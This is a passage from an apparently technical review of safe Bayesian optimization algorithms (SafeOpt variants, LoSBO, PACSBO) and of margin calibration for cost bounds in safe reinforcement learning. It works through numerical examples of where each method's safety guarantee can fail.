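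B is an upper limit on the function's norm, R describes the size of the noise, v is the noise variance assumed by the Gaussian process, and K holds the kernel values between measured settings. The determinant depends on where the algorithm has measured, whereas older formulas use the information capacity, which assumes the most informative measurements possible. With R = 0.1, v = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 20 measurements at one setting give a second term of 3.7, while 20 at unrelated settings give 9.9. An older formula has to allow for unrelated settings even when all the measurements were taken at one.

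The safety guarantee holds only if B is large enough. Mathematicians have many ways to express the norm, but Fiedler and colleagues know of none that lets engineers derive a value for B from what they know about a machine.

Their second algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), removes B from the safety test. It certifies a new setting if

measured safety score − E − L × distance ≥ threshold

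where E is the largest possible measurement error and L is the Lipschitz constant. If the algorithm measures a score of 2, and E is 0.2, L is 1.5 and the threshold is 0, it can certify every setting up to a distance of 1.2. The true score at the measured setting is at least 1.8, and over that distance it can fall by at most 1.8. If E and L are correct, this guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability.

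The Gaussian process now only determines which certified setting to try next. A poor multiplier or kernel can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe, so users can tune both freely.

SafeOpt already needed L, so LoSBO in effect replaces the limit on the norm with a limit on the noise. The noise limit is easier to interpret, but normally distributed noise is unbounded. If a user sets E to three standard deviations, there is a 2.7% chance that at least one of 20 readings is too high by more than E, which could lead LoSBO to certify an unsafe setting. L also has to come from outside the experiment, since estimating it from trials would require trials that are already safe. In their shorter 2025 paper, Fiedler and colleagues suggest getting L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations.

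In the previous section's tests on 100 random functions, LoSBO made no unsafe trials and failed to start exploring in 0.018% of runs, compared with 30.4% for Real-β-SafeOpt with the correct norm. Its final performance was 91%, compared with 82% for Real-β-SafeOpt. The tests favoured LoSBO because Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function, added 10%, and used noise with a known maximum. They set E to twice this maximum so that a safe setting close to the threshold would not produce a reading below it and cause a false alarm. There is no proof that LoSBO will explore well, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it can fail to on some unusual functions.

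*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) keeps the norm but estimates it from data. The norm of the Gaussian process's mean prediction is easy to compute, but it usually approaches the true norm from below as data accumulate, so using it directly would be unsafe. PACSBO instead trains a neural network on artificial functions with known norms to predict the true norm from the sequence of mean-prediction norms. It then generates many random functions that fit the measurements and checks the prediction against their average norm plus a statistical margin. If the prediction is still too low after a set number of random functions, PACSBO multiplies it by a safety factor.

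In three examples with a true norm of 1, the check required a value of at least 5.71 with 5 measurements, 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50. The estimate is therefore conservative at first and becomes less so as data arrive. PACSBO also estimates the norm separately for the region it has already explored, where the function may be smoother than elsewhere.

The proof assumes that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the true function. The statistical margin covers only the error from using a finite number of random functions, so it does not protect against a failure of this assumption. With 5,000 functions whose norms range from 0 to 10, the margin is just 0.17 at a confidence level of 90%. If the true function dips sharply between two measurements, its norm can be much larger than those of the random functions that pass through the same points. Tokmak and colleagues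 acknowledge that such functions exist and leave a safety proof for the complete algorithm to future work. In addition, the 90% confidence level applies to a single estimate, but PACSBO makes at least three in every iteration.

In one simulation, Tokmak and colleagues started SafeOpt and PACSBO with a norm that assumed the function was much smoother than it was. SafeOpt tried unsafe settings, while PACSBO corrected the norm and stayed safe. They also used PACSBO to tune two settings of a controller that balances a real pendulum, and no failure occurred in the 15 measurements shown in the published result. Even if these measurements were independent, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 18% at 95% confidence.

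| Algorithm | What the user has to supply for safety | What would make it unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Real-β-SafeOpt | Limits on the norm, the noise and the Lipschitz constant | A norm limit that is too low |
| LoSBO | The largest measurement error and the Lipschitz constant | A rare large error, or a function that changes faster than assumed |
| PACSBO | A kernel, a noise level and a range for the random functions | A function rougher than the random ones |

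### Adjusting the margin during training

Neural network critics have neither a norm nor a useful Lipschitz constant to start from, but an agent can compare their bounds with the costs of its recent episodes and adjust the margin as it learns. Upadhyay describes a rule of this kind, proposed by Gibbs and Candès in 2021, as a possible extension of UNIQ. After each comparison, the margin changes by

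η × (1 − δ) if the bound was too low, and −η × δ if it held

where η sets the size of the adjustments. With δ = 0.05 and η = 0.2, the margin rises by 0.19 after each failure and falls by 0.01 after each success. Nineteen successes cancel one failure, so the margin rises as long as more than 5% of the bounds fail.

The rule does not assume exchangeability. The total change in the margin is η times the difference between the actual number of failures and the permitted number. With η = 0.2, if the margin moves by no more than 10 over 1,000 comparisons, the failure rate is within 10/(0.2 × 1,000) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, of the target. If the margin moves by no more than 10 over 10,000 comparisons, the failure rate is within half a percentage point.

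This guarantee covers only the average over time, which is not enough for an agent that can damage itself. The bound could hold for 950 episodes, then fail for 50 in a row, and still average 95% coverage.

The rule can also fail when it adjusts the width multiplier β instead of an added margin. If the critics agree on a wrong cost, their standard deviation is close to zero, so the rule keeps raising β with almost no effect on the bound. In states where the critics disagree slightly, the same large β may block every action. Adding a margin that doesn't depend on disagreement avoids this, but it changes the bound by the same amount in familiar and unfamiliar states.

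MICE and Zhang, Lin and colleagues' agent correct their critics' average error instead. This error is easier to measure than coverage because a few noisy returns are enough to show whether a critic's estimates are too high or too low on average. However, correcting it does not give the bound a confidence level.

Every adjustment also comes late, since the agent knows the cost of an episode only at the end. An agent that updates its policy at every step makes 400 updates in a 400-step episode before it can correct the bound. However, a bound can fail without the agent exceeding the cost limit. If the limit is 10, the upper bound is 4 and the true cost is 5, the agent learns that the bound is too low while staying within the limit.

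### When the correction changes the data

Correcting a bound changes which actions the agent can take, so the data it collects afterward differ from the data used for the correction. Suppose a robot has a cost limit of 10 and can take one of two routes. Route B earns more reward and has a true cost of 12, but the critic keeps predicting 7. Route C has a cost of 4, which the critic predicts correctly. The robot computes each route's upper bound by adding a margin to the predicted cost, and it takes B whenever B's upper bound is within the limit. The margin is the 95th smallest error from the robot's latest 99 runs.

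When the latest 99 runs include five or more on B, each with an error of 5, the margin is 5. The bound for B is then 12, and the robot switches to C, where its errors are zero. Once only four of the latest 99 runs are on B, the margin drops to zero, the bound for B falls to 7, and the robot takes B again. It settles into a cycle of five runs on B and 95 on C. The bound holds in exactly 95% of runs, as guaranteed, but it fails on every run on B, the dangerous route.

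A separate margin for each route would break this cycle, because runs on C would no longer erase the errors from B. But in a large environment, someone has to decide which situations belong together, and each group needs its own calibration data. A route's margin can also become permanent, because the robot stops taking the route once a few unlucky runs have made the margin too large.

If the margin is part of the critics' training targets, it changes their predictions, so the errors measured earlier no longer match the critics' current errors. UNIQ therefore recomputes its scale every 5,000 training steps. Upadhyay notes that the conformal guarantee holds at the moment of calibration, but not throughout training. In his experiments, the scale stabilized only after about 300,000 of one million steps.

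An agent could instead calibrate a frozen policy and then change it only slightly. Gan and colleagues note earlier work showing that coverage falls by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new situations. If this distance is 3%, a 95% bound still holds at least 92% of the time. But small changes to a policy add up over an episode. If the new policy chooses a different action in 0.1% of steps, a third of 400-step episodes contain at least one such step, and the guaranteed coverage falls to about 62%. The actual loss may be far smaller, but the agent would have to run the new policy to find out.

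Real-β-SafeOpt, LoSBO and bounds from visit counts all remain valid when the policy changes, because their guarantees cover every state or setting at once, however the agent chose its measurements. But they need a finite number of states or correct limits on noise and smoothness.
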